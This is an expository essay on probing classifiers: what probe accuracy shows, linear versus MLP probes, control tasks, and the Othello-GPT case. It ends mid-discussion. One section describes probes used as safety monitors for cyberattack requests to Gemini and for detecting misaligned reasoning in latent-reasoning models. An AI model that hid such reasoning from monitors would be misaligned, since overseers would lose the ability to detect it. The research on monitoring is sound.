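# What Linear Probe Accuracy Shows About Neural Representations, and How Complex a Probe Should Be

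## What is a probe, and what can its accuracy be taken to show?

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on the internal activations of a neural network to predict some property of the network's input, such as whether a word is a noun or whether a request is harmful. The network does not change during this training. When the probe predicts the property well, researchers often conclude that the network "encodes" that property. The method dates from about 2015 and is now one of the most common tools for studying the internals of neural networks. For most of that time, people have argued about what a successful probe shows and whether probes should be simple or powerful.

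### Layers, tokens and representations

A neural network that processes language turns text into lists of numbers (vectors) and transforms them through a series of layers. Each layer combines the previous layer's vectors using learned weights, then applies a non-linear function. The vector a layer produces for a whole input, or for one part of it, is called a representation. It may have hundreds or thousands of entries, and usually nobody can tell by inspection what any one of them stands for. In the critical review *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) names this opacity as a main motive for early work on probing.

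The sentence "love is blind and love is kind" has seven tokens, or word occurrences, but only five word types, because "love" and "is" each appear twice. fastText, an older system, gives each word type one vector, so "love" has the same vector wherever it appears. In a contextual representation, a token's vector depends on the sentence around it. ELMo, a recurrent network from 2018 that processes the sentence in both directions, produces contextual vectors. So does BERT, a slightly later Google model built on the transformer, the architecture behind today's chatbots. Both models are old now, but much of the debate about probes was about them, and its reasoning does not depend on the model.

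### A probing experiment, step by step

Part-of-speech tagging is the task of labelling each word as a noun, a verb, an adjective and so on. The word "love" is a noun in "love is blind" but a verb in "they love the sea". *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) uses "love is blind" to make the point that the tag depends on the context, so a vector that represents only the word "love" is not enough to determine it.

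The experimenter first needs sentences that people have already labelled. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used the Penn Treebank, a hand-annotated collection of English text, with 45 tags and 39,832 training sentences. They ran the sentences through ELMo with its weights frozen and paired each token's first-layer vector with its tag. The vector for "love" in "love is blind" is paired with a noun tag, and the vector for "love" in "they love the sea" with a verb tag. If the weights were not frozen, a high score might reflect what the network had learned about tags during training, and would be poor evidence of what its vectors held before.

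The probe then receives one vector at a time, without the sentence, and outputs a probability for each tag. Training adjusts the probe's own weights until the right tags get high probability. So if the probe tags both uses of "love" correctly, any information it used from "is blind" or "they" must have been in the vector.

Finally, the experimenter scores the probe on sentences that were not used to train it. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe tagged 97.2% of the tokens in such sentences correctly. Having nearly the same text in both the training and test sets can raise a probe's score. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) trains a probe to identify which sentence the experimenters injected into a model's activations, and one of its experiments groups the trials by passage so that no passage supplies both training and test items.

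When a probe predicts a property of a whole text, there is no obvious single vector to use as its input, and researchers choose differently. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses the vector at the sentence's last token, which is usually a punctuation mark. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), Kramár, Engels and colleagues score every token and, in their simplest probe, average the scores.

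An accuracy of, say, 97.2% means little on its own because, as Belinkov points out, a probe's score depends on the probe, the network, the data the network learned from and the data the probe learned from. Experimenters therefore compare the score with a baseline, such as the score from always guessing the most common label, from a system like fastText that gives each word type a single vector, or from the same network with random weights. Random weights make a more demanding baseline than one might expect, since a probe can decode a good deal even from a network that has learned nothing. Some experimenters also set a ceiling, such as human performance or the score of a dedicated model that is free to learn the task from the raw text. Baselines for part-of-speech tagging are high because, as Pimentel and colleagues note, words are not very ambiguous in their part of speech, although some,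 such as "love", can be a noun or a verb. A probe can therefore tag many words correctly by recognising the word.

### Linear and non-linear probes

Write $h$ for the representation of one token, a column of $d$ numbers. A linear probe computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$$

where the matrix $W$ has one row for each tag and $b$ has one number for each tag. Multiplying row $k$ of $W$ with $h$, entry by entry, summing, and adding $b_k$ gives a score $z_k$ for tag $k$. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one, by setting the probability of tag $k$ to $e^{z_k} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. With only two classes the formula reduces to logistic regression: a single weight vector $w$, and a probability $\sigma(w \cdot h + b)$ with $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* uses this version, with a penalty on large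 weights.

An MLP probe (for multi-layer perceptron) puts at least one hidden layer in between. With one hidden layer it computes

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}(W_2\, g(W_1 h + b_1) + b_2)$$

where $g$ replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the others alone. That small step does all the work. Without it the two matrices would multiply out into one, and the probe would be linear again. Suppose that a property holds exactly when one of two entries of $h$ is positive and the other is negative. No single weighted sum of the entries separates the cases, whereas an MLP with a few hidden units can.

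The two kinds of probe also differ greatly in size. For vectors of 1,024 entries and 45 tags, $W$ has 46,080 weights. An MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units, the default in Hewitt and Liang's experiments, has over a million, which gives it ample capacity to learn something that the vectors did not make explicit.

### Entropy and cross-entropy

Accuracy measures only whether the probe's top guess was right, not how confident the probe was, so several papers in this debate measure in bits instead.

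The entropy of a tag $T$ is the average uncertainty about it before anyone has looked at the vector:

$$H(T) = -\sum_t p(t) \log_2 p(t)$$

Suppose "love" is a noun half the time and a verb half the time. The entropy of its tag is then 1 bit, the same as that of a fair coin flip. Cross-entropy measures how badly a probe's probabilities fit the true tags. It is the average, over held-out tokens, of $-\log_2 q$, where $q$ is the probability the probe gave to the right tag. Training usually minimizes the same quantity, up to the base of the logarithm.

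Suppose a probe receives the vectors of four held-out tokens of "love". It assigns probability 0.8 to the right tag on three of them, a loss of 0.32 bits each, and 0.4 on the fourth, a loss of 1.32 bits. Its accuracy is 75% and its average loss is 0.57 bits, so it has removed slightly less than half of the original 1 bit of uncertainty. If it instead assigned the right tag a probability of only 0.01 on the fourth token, its accuracy would still be 75%, but the loss on that token would be 6.64 bits and the average would rise to 1.90 bits. That is worse than the 1 bit from ignoring the vectors and giving each tag a probability of 0.5.

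Pimentel and colleagues measured an entropy of 3.61 bits for a set of 16 English part-of-speech tags. The entropy would have been 4 bits if the tags were equally common. A probe on BERT's vectors reached a cross-entropy of 0.23 bits. Subtracting this from 3.61 gives their estimate of the mutual information between tag and vector, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other on average.

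### Five meanings of "the representation encodes X"

When a probe predicts part of speech accurately, the experimenter may write that the representation encodes part of speech. That claim can mean at least five things.

1. This probe predicts part of speech from these vectors, on this data, better than some stated baseline.
2. Information about part of speech is present in the vectors.
3. That information is easy to extract.
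4. That information is arranged along a direction in the space of vectors.
5. The model uses that information when it produces its output.

Held-out accuracy directly supports only the claim about this probe on this data. Each of the other claims needs a further premise, and the dispute over probes is about those premises. Authors often left their claims vague, which has not helped. Belinkov collected the words that early papers used for what a good score shows, such as "quality", "readability" and "extractability", and found that the papers often did not define them precisely.

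Even the modest claim holds only for the data used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that linear probes for harmful requests clearly beat keyword matching on prompts designed to defeat it. On an independent set of prompts, much of that advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

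If a probe can reliably beat the baseline on a large enough supply of fresh data, the vectors contain information about the tag. This is a weak finding, because even the bare string "love is blind" contains the information that "love" is a noun. A low score may mean that the information is missing, or that the probe was too weak to extract it. Some early papers treated low accuracy as evidence of absence. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, list that conclusion among the inappropriate uses of probing. They also warn of the opposite error, in which a very flexible probe seems to find a property in noise, probably because the test set was too small to expose the mistake.

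Many researchers who favour simple probes want to know how easily information can be extracted from a representation, as Pimentel and colleagues acknowledge. Accuracy alone cannot show this, because ease also depends on how complex the probe is and how much training data it needs. If a linear probe reaches 97% after 400 training sentences and a large MLP reaches 97% after 40,000, the linear probe's result is much stronger evidence that the information is easy to extract.

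A two-class linear probe measures how far $h$ extends along its weight vector $w$. Concluding that the model stores the property along $w$ requires assuming that the model represents that property linearly, and that the probe found the model's direction and not a neighbouring one that also separates the examples. The first assumption draws on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks encode high-level concepts as directions or flat subspaces. Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, distinguish a weak form, in which some features are linear, from a strong form, in which all are. They judge the weak form much better supported, but it does not establish that any particular property is linear.

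A probing experiment can hardly show whether the model uses what the probe decodes, because the model's own output plays no part once the experimenter has stored the vectors. Later layers may ignore the decoded information, and Barez and colleagues give the example of information left over from earlier processing. Testing for use requires changing the vector inside the running model and seeing whether the output changes. Some early work overlooked the difference between decoding a property and showing that the model uses it. Belinkov cites a 2018 paper by Hupkes, Veldhoen and Zuidema, who worried that a complex probe might pick up features that the network does not use. That worry is fair, but it applies to simple probes as well, since a network may not use a property even if it is easy to extract.

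Researchers disagree about how complex a probe should be largely because they want its accuracy to show different things. Pimentel and colleagues want to measure how much information a representation contains, so they recommend the best-performing probe available, however large. Hewitt and Liang ask whether a high score reflects the representation or whether the probe has "just learned the task", and they check by training the probe on a control task with random labels.

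### Probes in 2026

Probes are also used on newer language models and for purposes other than studying grammar. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in users' prompts to Gemini, and their findings informed probes that the company has since deployed. They justify using probes by their low cost, since Gemini computes its activations anyway and the only extra expense is running the probe. When they passed only the uncertain cases to a second language model, the combination had a lower test loss than that model alone, at roughly one-fiftieth of the inference cost.

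To justify using a probe as a monitor of this kind, we only need to show that it predicts accurately on the prompts users actually send. This was the hard part, because probes trained on short prompts failed on long ones. The justification doesn't favour a linear probe over another probe that takes little compute, and the one Kramár and colleagues selected has hidden layers and a mechanism for weighting tokens.

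Other authors choose linear probes because of what they hope to infer. *Ulterior Motives* (2026) looks for misaligned reasoning in models that reason in vectors instead of words. It uses logistic regression, arguing that high accuracy on transfer data would imply "a consistent direction" for misalignment, which is a claim about the geometry of the model's representations. The paper also mentions monitoring that takes little compute.

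In *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026) gave models a written description of someone turning around in a room and asked which object was in view at the end. Linear probes recovered the direction and angle of each turn with over 99% accuracy at most layers. Yet Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the models they probed, answered correctly only 48.7% of the time. As the paper notes, the prompt states each direction and angle outright, which makes the high probe accuracy less striking. The model's overall orientation after several turns, which the prompt does not state, was much harder to decode.

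They give two reasons for using only linear probes. First, an MLP might solve the task by itself, which would make any conclusion about the representation less certain. Second, when they tried MLPs, accuracy went up but the ranking of the models and the rise and fall across layers stayed the same. The second reason supports comparisons between models and between layers, but it doesn't show how much of the extra accuracy came from the vectors and how much from the probe.

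## Why do many researchers prefer linear probes?

A linear probe can only form weighted sums of a representation's entries and compare them. Researchers who prefer linear probes see this limitation as an advantage. If a linear probe can predict a property, the network has presumably done most of the computation already, whereas a larger probe might have done it itself. These researchers also argue from how networks are trained, and they like that linear probes are easy to compare across layers and have weights that are easy to inspect.

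### Measuring progress through the layers

In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) studied networks that classify images. The last step of such a network is a linear classifier, like a linear probe. Training lowers that classifier's cross-entropy, which pushes the network to make the classes linearly separable in its final representation, meaning that weighted sums of the entries are enough to tell them apart. A linear probe at an earlier layer measures how close the classes are to being linearly separable at that point. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers placed throughout the network.

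They had a reason for not measuring information instead. Each layer computes its output from the previous layer's output alone, so it cannot add information about what is in the image. The data processing inequality states this formally. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then

$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information. By this measure the raw pixels are at least as good as any later layer, and the network only ever loses information. Alain and Bengio illustrate the problem with a picture of a lion next to a dump of an image file as rows of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain more information, but only the picture is any help to someone who needs to run away. Neuroscientists call a similar problem "decoding from the retina", as *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) explains. A powerful enough decoder might identify objects from the retina's signals, but that wouldn't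 show that the retina recognises objects. Likewise, a probe of unlimited power, with unlimited training data, would do at least as well on the pixels as on the last layer, and its scores would not show what the layers in between had achieved.

Linear probe scores do change from layer to layer. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error was 99% on the input, 94% after the first block of layers, 76% after the seventh, 51% after the thirteenth and 31% after the sixteenth and last. The error rose only once, by one percentage point. Alain and Bengio found the same gradual improvement in Inception v3, another large image classifier, and in a small network that classifies handwritten digits.

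Some of the improvement across ResNet-50 may come from the later probes having more inputs. To keep the probes small, Alain and Bengio pooled each channel (the grid of activations for one learned feature) over the whole image into one number. The number of channels grows from 256 in the first blocks to 2,048 in the last, so the last probes had eight times as many inputs as the first. If they pooled the input image in the same way, the probe there had only three numbers, one for each colour, and its 99% error means very little. But the extra inputs can't explain most of the improvement, because the error fell from 77% to 51% across six consecutive blocks that all have 1,024 channels.

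Before the digit network was trained, when all its weights were random, probe error already fell from 8% on the input to 2% at a later layer, with the biggest drop right after the first non-linear step. So even a steady improvement from layer to layer needs to be compared with a random-weights baseline.

Linear probes also make layers easier to compare because training one is a convex problem, so the loss has no suboptimal local minima where training could get stuck. If a linear probe does better at layer 9 than at layer 8, the difference isn't due to a luckier initialization. MLP probes lack this property, and Alain and Bengio gave that as a drawback when they called multi-layer probes premature.

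One of their experiments shows why such comparisons are useful. They built an excessively deep network of 128 layers and added a connection that let the signal bypass the first half. The network trained without any sign of a problem in its loss, but probes at each layer showed that the first half carried no useful signal.

In all these experiments, the probes predicted the same classes as the network itself. The argument from the last layer is strongest in that case, but many later users of linear probes have relied on it where it's much weaker. A language model's final layer also feeds a linear classifier, which predicts the next token, so training pushes the model to make the next token linearly separable. Training doesn't directly push the model to do the same for the current word's part of speech, or for whether the user's request is harmful.

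### When the probe does the computing

Suppose a representation has two entries, $x_1$ and $x_2$, each either 0 or 1, and the label is 1 when they differ. This function is called exclusive or, or XOR. A linear probe computes a score $s(x_1, x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + b$ and answers 1 when the score is positive. To get all four cases right, it would need $s(0,1)$ and $s(1,0)$ to be positive and $s(0,0)$ and $s(1,1)$ to be negative. But

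$$s(0,1) + s(1,0) = w_1 + w_2 + 2b = s(0,0) + s(1,1)$$

so the same number would have to be both positive and negative. Three out of four is the best a linear probe can do. The score $x_1 + x_2 - 0.5$, for example, is wrong only when both entries are 1.

An MLP probe needs only two hidden units to classify all four cases correctly. One computes $g(x_1 - x_2)$ and the other $g(x_2 - x_1)$, where $g$ sets negative numbers to zero as before. Their sum is 1 when the entries differ and 0 when they match.

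The MLP probe predicts the label correctly because the two entries determine it. But no entry or weighted sum of entries represents whether the two differ, so the probe has to compute that itself. Now suppose the network's next layer computes the XOR and stores it as a third entry. A linear probe goes from three cases right to all four, which shows the layer at which the network did the computation. The MLP probe gets all four right at both layers, so its accuracy doesn't show where the computation happened.

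In practice, a trained linear probe does worse than three out of four. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, placed two binary features in a 64-dimensional space and trained probes to predict whether the features were equal. The linear probe scored 50.1%, about chance, while a probe that could also multiply pairs of entries scored 100%. The linear probe falls to chance because training minimizes cross-entropy rather than the number of mistakes. When the four cases are equally common, a linear probe minimizes cross-entropy by setting every weight to zero and giving each case a probability of one half.

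The more a probe can compute, the less we learn about the network from its success. A linear probe's success is evidence that the activations already represent the property explicitly, or at least something closely correlated with it. An MLP probe's success is evidence that a small network can work the property out from the activations, which is a weaker claim. Davies and Khakzar (2024) give an extreme example in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*. Some image-captioning systems have a large language model trained on top of a frozen image encoder. Formally, that language model is a probe on the encoder, but nobody would conclude from its fluent captions that the encoder represents English grammar.

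### Black and white, or mine and theirs

A network that plays the board game Othello is a real case with the same structure. Two players, black and white, take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each move flips the opposing discs caught in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own, so one move can change the colour of discs far away.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. The network learned to predict a legal next move from the list of previous moves, without being given the board or the rules, and its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time. To test whether the network kept track of the board, Li and colleagues trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty.

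Linear probes did badly on the trained network, where their lowest error was 20.4%, compared with 26.7% on a network with random weights. MLP probes got down to 1.7% on the trained network but stayed above 25% on the random one. Li and colleagues concluded that if the trained network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form.

That was a reasonable interpretation. Comparing against a random network ruled out the most obvious worry, that the MLP probe was reconstructing the board from traces of the moves, because those traces should survive in a random network too. But the probe could still have been combining two things that the trained network had computed separately.

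This is probably what happened. Nanda's blog post, *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, describes neurons that fired on every other move. The network predicts moves for both players, and the next move depends on which discs belong to the player whose turn it is, not on which discs are black or white. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to predict "mine", "yours" or "empty". The table gives error rates at four of the eight depths they measured, with depths numbered from 0.

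| Probe and labels | Depth 0 | Depth 2 | Depth 4 | Depth 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear: black, white, empty | 37.8% | 25.1% | 25.0% | 25.2% |
| MLP: black, white, empty | 36.6% | 6.7% | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| Linear: mine, yours, empty | 9.1% | 2.8% | 1.0% | 0.4% |

With the new labels, the linear probe beat the MLP probe at every depth.

The link between the two sets of labels is an XOR. A disc is white when exactly one of the statements "this disc belongs to the opponent" and "it is white's turn" is true. If both are true, the disc belongs to the opponent, who is black. If neither is true, it belongs to the player to move, who is black. A linear probe for colour therefore faces the same problem as the linear probe with two binary entries. Its error rate fits this explanation well. About 47% of the squares are occupied, so a probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of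 the rest at random would be wrong about 24% of the time.

Nanda also trained linear colour probes on only odd or only even moves, which fixes whose turn it is and removes the XOR. These probes were almost perfectly accurate and transferred reasonably well to the other half of the moves once he flipped their output. He speculates that the original MLP probe had extracted "my colour" and "whose turn" and combined them. Nobody seems to have examined that probe to check, but the odd-and-even result makes very different explanations hard to believe.

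Linear probes were not clearly better in this case. The network did represent the board even though the linear colour probe failed, so taking that failure as proof of absence would have been a serious mistake. The MLP probe correctly showed that the information was there, but it gave a misleading picture of its form. Only the two results together showed that something needed explaining.

Whether a representation counts as linear can also depend on which labels the experimenter chooses. Nanda and colleagues imagine a neuron whose activation is the squared distance between two objects. One could call this a non-linear representation of distance, or a linear representation of squared distance, which is the quantity that appears in Newton's law of gravity. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) draw a similar lesson from Othello, arguing that a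 claim of linearity is well defined only relative to a particular model, layer, feature and dataset.

When a linear probe fails, its defender can always look for a different feature and will sometimes succeed by luck. A prediction made in advance is stronger evidence. Nanda reports learning afterwards that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the MLP probe was computing on top of an underlying linear representation, while Martin Wattenberg, who co-wrote the original study, had expected a truly non-linear one. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) later also found linear board representations in Othello networks, and in the deeper networks these were generally clearer in later layers.

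### What the weights are good for

The weights of a two-class linear probe form a vector as long as the representation, so one can compare it directly with other vectors inside the network. This is especially useful in a transformer. Each component of a transformer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream. If the representation is a sum $h = c_1 + c_2 + \dots$ of such outputs, then the probe's score splits up in the same way:

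$$w \cdot h = w \cdot c_1 + w \cdot c_2 + \dots$$

When a representation is a sum of components, a linear probe's score splits into one term per component, so the experimenter can see how much each contributed. An MLP probe's score doesn't split this way, because applying the MLP $g$ to a sum is not the same as applying it to each part and adding the results.

Nanda and colleagues used a linear probe to explain how the Othello network tracks empty squares. They compared the probe's direction for "A4 is empty" with the vector that attention heads in the first layer, which carry information from one token to another, write when a player has moved to A4. Averaged over the 60 playable squares, the cosine similarity was −0.86, where −1 would mean exactly opposite directions. So the network marks a square as played, and the probe detects emptiness as the lack of that mark. The similarity also makes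 it less likely that the probe's direction merely happened to separate the training examples. They also used the same directions to edit the network's representation of the board and change its moves, which is a separate kind of evidence.

Lee and Kondor defend linear probes on mathematical grounds. If two networks give identical output scores for every input and both end in a linear classifier, then under mild conditions their final representations can differ only by an invertible matrix and a shift, $h' = Ah + c$. The choice between $h$ and $h'$ is arbitrary, so whether a probe can find a property should not depend on which one is used. Linear probes meet this requirement because substituting $h = A^{-1}(h' - c)$ into $w \cdot h + b$ gives another weighted sum plus a constant. For every linear probe on one network, there is therefore a linear probe on the other that produces the same scores.

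Other probes also pass the symmetry test. Lee and Kondor add a simplicity requirement, that the possible scores form a linear space of finite dimension, and prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree satisfy both conditions. Linear probes are the degree-one case, but quadratic probes, which can solve XOR, also satisfy both. An MLP probe passes the symmetry test, because its first matrix can absorb the change from $h$ to $h'$, but it doesn't meet the simplicity requirement. The theorem is a good reason to avoid probes that depend on an arbitrary choice of coordinates, such as a probe restricted to a few hand-picked entries, but a much weaker reason to use only linear probes.

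### Do the middle layers have to be linear?

Lee and Kondor's argument and Alain and Bengio's both start from the last layer. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that middle layers may have other symmetries and might justify richer probes. Lee, Canby and colleagues find the same limitation in two other theoretical papers that are often cited for the idea that language models represent concepts linearly. Both papers define the model by the step from its last representation to the next token, so their proofs don't cover the earlier layers that most probing studies focus on.

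Saphra and Lopez (2018) had raised this objection years earlier in *Understanding Learning Dynamics Of Language Models with SVCCA*. They argue that a network may still encode a property such as part of speech when a simple probe fails to extract it, because training does not shape most intermediate representations to make such properties linearly extractable.

They give an example from recurrent networks. Suppose a probe cannot extract a word's tag from the embedding layer, which holds one vector per word type, but can extract it from the recurrent layer above. The embedding may already encode the tag in a form that suits the recurrent layer, which combines the embedding with a running summary of the sentence. The probe has no such summary, so these results don't show that the tag depends heavily on context. This objection applies to ordinary MLP probes as much as to linear ones, because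 an MLP's extra computing power doesn't make up for the missing input.

Each transformer layer contains an MLP block, which has the same form as an MLP probe without its softmax. So if "easy to extract" means "available to the network's next layer in one step", a linear probe is too weak a test, because it can miss information that the next layer's MLP block could extract. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2022) propose in *The Architectural Bottleneck Principle* that a probe testing whether a component can extract some information should have the same form as that component. That makes the probe linear for the last layer, but not for an attention head.

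An attention head computes how much weight one word gives another by applying a matrix to each of the two words' vectors and taking the dot product of the results. Pimentel and colleagues trained a probe of this form to recover a sentence's syntax tree from BERT's vectors. They estimated that an English sentence carries an average of 31.2 bits of information about its tree, of which the probe extracted up to 28.0. When they forced the two matrices to be the same, as in some earlier probes for syntax, it extracted only 23. The results showed what BERT's attention heads could extract, though BERT's actual attention weights did not look much like syntax trees.

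The multiplication matters because some relations between words are XORs. For example, a subject and a verb agree when both are singular or both are plural. Lee and Kondor tested this on three small Pythia language models. They trained linear probes on individual words, then trained a second stage to judge whether two words agreed from their probe scores. They measured success as the probability that the second stage ranks a matching pair above a mismatched one, where 0.5 is guessing. A linear second stage was too weak for this relation, reaching only 0.73 to 0.76, while one built around the product of two weighted sums reached 0.90 to 0.96. A full quadratic had far more parameters but reached only 0.82 to 0.87 because it overfitted the training pairs.

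Defenders of linear probes have a good reply to the point about the next layer. Networks are mostly matrix multiplications with non-linear steps in between, as Nanda puts it, and every component of a transformer begins with a matrix multiplication. A hidden unit in the next MLP block computes $g(w \cdot h + b)$, so the input to its non-linear step is a single weighted sum, the same kind of sum a linear probe computes. If a feature lies along a direction, every unit in every later layer can read it, in any combination with other features. If the feature exists only as the XOR of two others, the next layer has to use some of its units to compute it. On this view, a linear probe tests what the network has computed so far, while an MLP probe tests what it could compute with one more step.

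I'm inclined to accept this as an account of what a linear probe's success means, but it is much weaker support for the claim that networks must store their features linearly.

Linear features are convenient for later layers, which is a reason to expect them, but researchers have found exceptions, such as days of the week arranged in a circle. Nanda and colleagues leave to future work a full explanation of why linear features emerge. Until there is one, a linear probe's failure on a middle layer is poor evidence that the property is missing.

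Even a linear probe's success is harder to interpret than the case for weak probes suggests, because linear probes are not always that weak. Alain and Bengio worried that a probe with very many inputs would overfit, making its score meaningless. With words, a more specific danger is that the probe just identifies each word and outputs its usual tag. Saphra and Lopez point out that, given enough training examples, probes often do better on random word vectors than on any intermediate representation from a trained network.

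## Can a probe learn the task by itself?

A probe that tags words accurately from random vectors must have learned the tags from its own training examples, because random vectors contain no grammatical information. A probe could also learn the tags this way when given vectors from a trained network, and its accuracy alone wouldn't show whether it had. Researchers check for this by training the probe on vectors from an untrained network, or on a task that no network could have learned.

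### Probes on untrained networks

Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, on tasks such as translation and next-word prediction. They compared these with an LSTM left at its random initial weights. They trained an MLP probe with 1,000 hidden units on each network's vectors to predict part of speech. They also scored a baseline that ignored the vectors and gave each word its most frequent tag in the probe's training data.

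| Probe's training data | Most frequent tag for each word | Untrained LSTM, first layer | Best trained LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.8% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.6% | 96.1% |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% |

With all the data, the untrained LSTM was only about 3 points behind the best trained one. The gap was about 8 points on CCG supertagging, a harder task that gives each word one of 1,327 labels describing how it combines with the words around it. On this task, a probe scored 71.6% on random word vectors, the same as giving each word its most frequent label, and 85.4% after those vectors had passed through the untrained LSTM. An LSTM mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, and even a random mixture preserves a lot of information about which words they were.

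Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was identifying the neighbouring words from the vectors and memorising which combinations went with which tags. Memorising combinations takes many examples, which would explain why, with 1% of the data, the probe on the untrained LSTM was less accurate than predicting tags without the vectors.

To test this, they trained probes to identify a neighbouring word from a token's vector. Probes were more accurate on the untrained LSTM's vectors than on those of any trained LSTM. The trained networks therefore preserved less information about exactly which words were nearby, yet the best of them still gave higher tagging accuracy, so their advantage on tagging can't come from exact word identities alone.

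An untrained network can score higher than a trained one. With all the probe data, an untrained LSTM beat all the autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce their own input. But with 1% of the data, the first layer of every autoencoder beat the first layer of the untrained LSTM. A comparison using only one amount of probe data could have ranked these networks either way.

### Control tasks

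Hewitt and Liang kept the same network but changed the labels. To build a control task for part of speech, they assigned each word type in the corpus one of the 45 tags at random, in proportion to how common the tags are in real text. Every token of a word then got the same tag, regardless of the sentence around it. If "love" was assigned the tag for numbers, for example, it was labelled a number everywhere in the corpus. They trained a probe on these labels, using the same ELMo vectors as before, and scored it on held-out sentences.

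They call the two ingredients structure and randomness. Structure means the label depends only on the word type, so a label the probe learns in training is still correct in the test. Randomness means each word type's label is drawn independently, so knowing the label of "love" doesn't help predict the label of "hate". The probe therefore has to recognise each word from its vector and memorise that word's label separately.

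A probe can only guess the label of a word that wasn't in its training data, which limits its accuracy. If 3% of the test tokens are such words and a tenth of the guesses are right, the highest expected accuracy is 97.3%.

Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task. Hewitt and Liang want probes with high selectivity, which learn the real tags well and the random ones badly. They also built a control task for dependency edges. In a dependency tree, almost every word attaches to another word, called its head, as an adjective attaches to a noun. The probe must identify each word's head. In the control version, each word type randomly receives one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. For this task they replaced the linear probe with a bilinear one, which scores a pair of words using a single matrix between their two vectors.

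| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, linear, default | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Part of speech, linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Part of speech, MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Part of speech, MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear, default | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency edges, bilinear, 0.4 dropout | 90.4% | 73.7% | 16.7 |
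| Dependency edges, MLP, default | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |
| Dependency edges, MLP, weight decay 0.1 | 90.5% | 84.3% | 6.2 |

All these results come from ELMo's first layer, and the MLPs have one hidden layer. In part-of-speech tagging, the linear probe and the default MLP were almost equally accurate, but the MLP was far better at learning random tags. Hewitt and Liang conclude that the MLP's tiny advantage on the real tags may simply reflect a more powerful probe.

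The dependency results favour simple probes less clearly. The default bilinear probe has a selectivity of 6.6 in the results table, not the 16.7 given in the paper's text. The table gives 16.7 for the version with dropout, which randomly sets 40% of the inputs to zero during training.

The default MLP learned the control task's random dependency rules slightly better than the real grammar. Both tasks have the same possible outputs, but the control task is easier in one respect, because each word follows one of three fixed rules, while a real head can be almost any word in the sentence. Selectivity near zero therefore doesn't show that ELMo had learned nothing useful about syntax. In a separate comparison, the same kind of MLP found 92.5% of heads using ELMo's first layer, compared with 86.5% using an untrained network.

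Some ways of limiting a probe worked much better than others. Cutting the MLP's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered its accuracy by 0.1 points on the real tags and 12.2 points on the random ones. Limiting the linear probe to rank 10, which makes it reduce each vector to ten numbers before scoring the tags, also helped. So did weight decay, a penalty on large weights, but only at some settings. Training on fewer sentences helped for part of speech but greatly reduced accuracy on dependency edges. Dropout, the most popular method at the time, made the part-of-speech MLPs slightly less selective. Stopping training early had little effect on part of speech.

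Even after this tuning, the MLPs remained the most accurate probes for dependency edges. Hewitt and Liang infer that some of ELMo's information about syntax isn't available to a bilinear probe, and they accept that an MLP may sometimes be the better choice.

Selectivity also changed how the layers compared. A linear probe on ELMo's second layer scored 96.6%, slightly below the first layer's 97.2% and barely above the 96.3% from an untrained network that received ELMo's own word embeddings. But the second layer's selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the second layer makes words harder to identify, so a probe that does well there must rely more on something closer to part of speech itself. They leave open which layer represents part of speech better. Alain and Bengio had compared probes to thermometers,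 but Hewitt and Liang prefer to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

### How much can a linear probe memorise?

The linear probe scores 71.2% on random tags, much lower than the MLP's 92.8%, but that still takes a lot of memorising. A theorem Thomas Cover published in 1965 explains how a linear probe can memorise so much. It gives the number of ways to label $N$ points with two labels that a linear classifier can reproduce perfectly.

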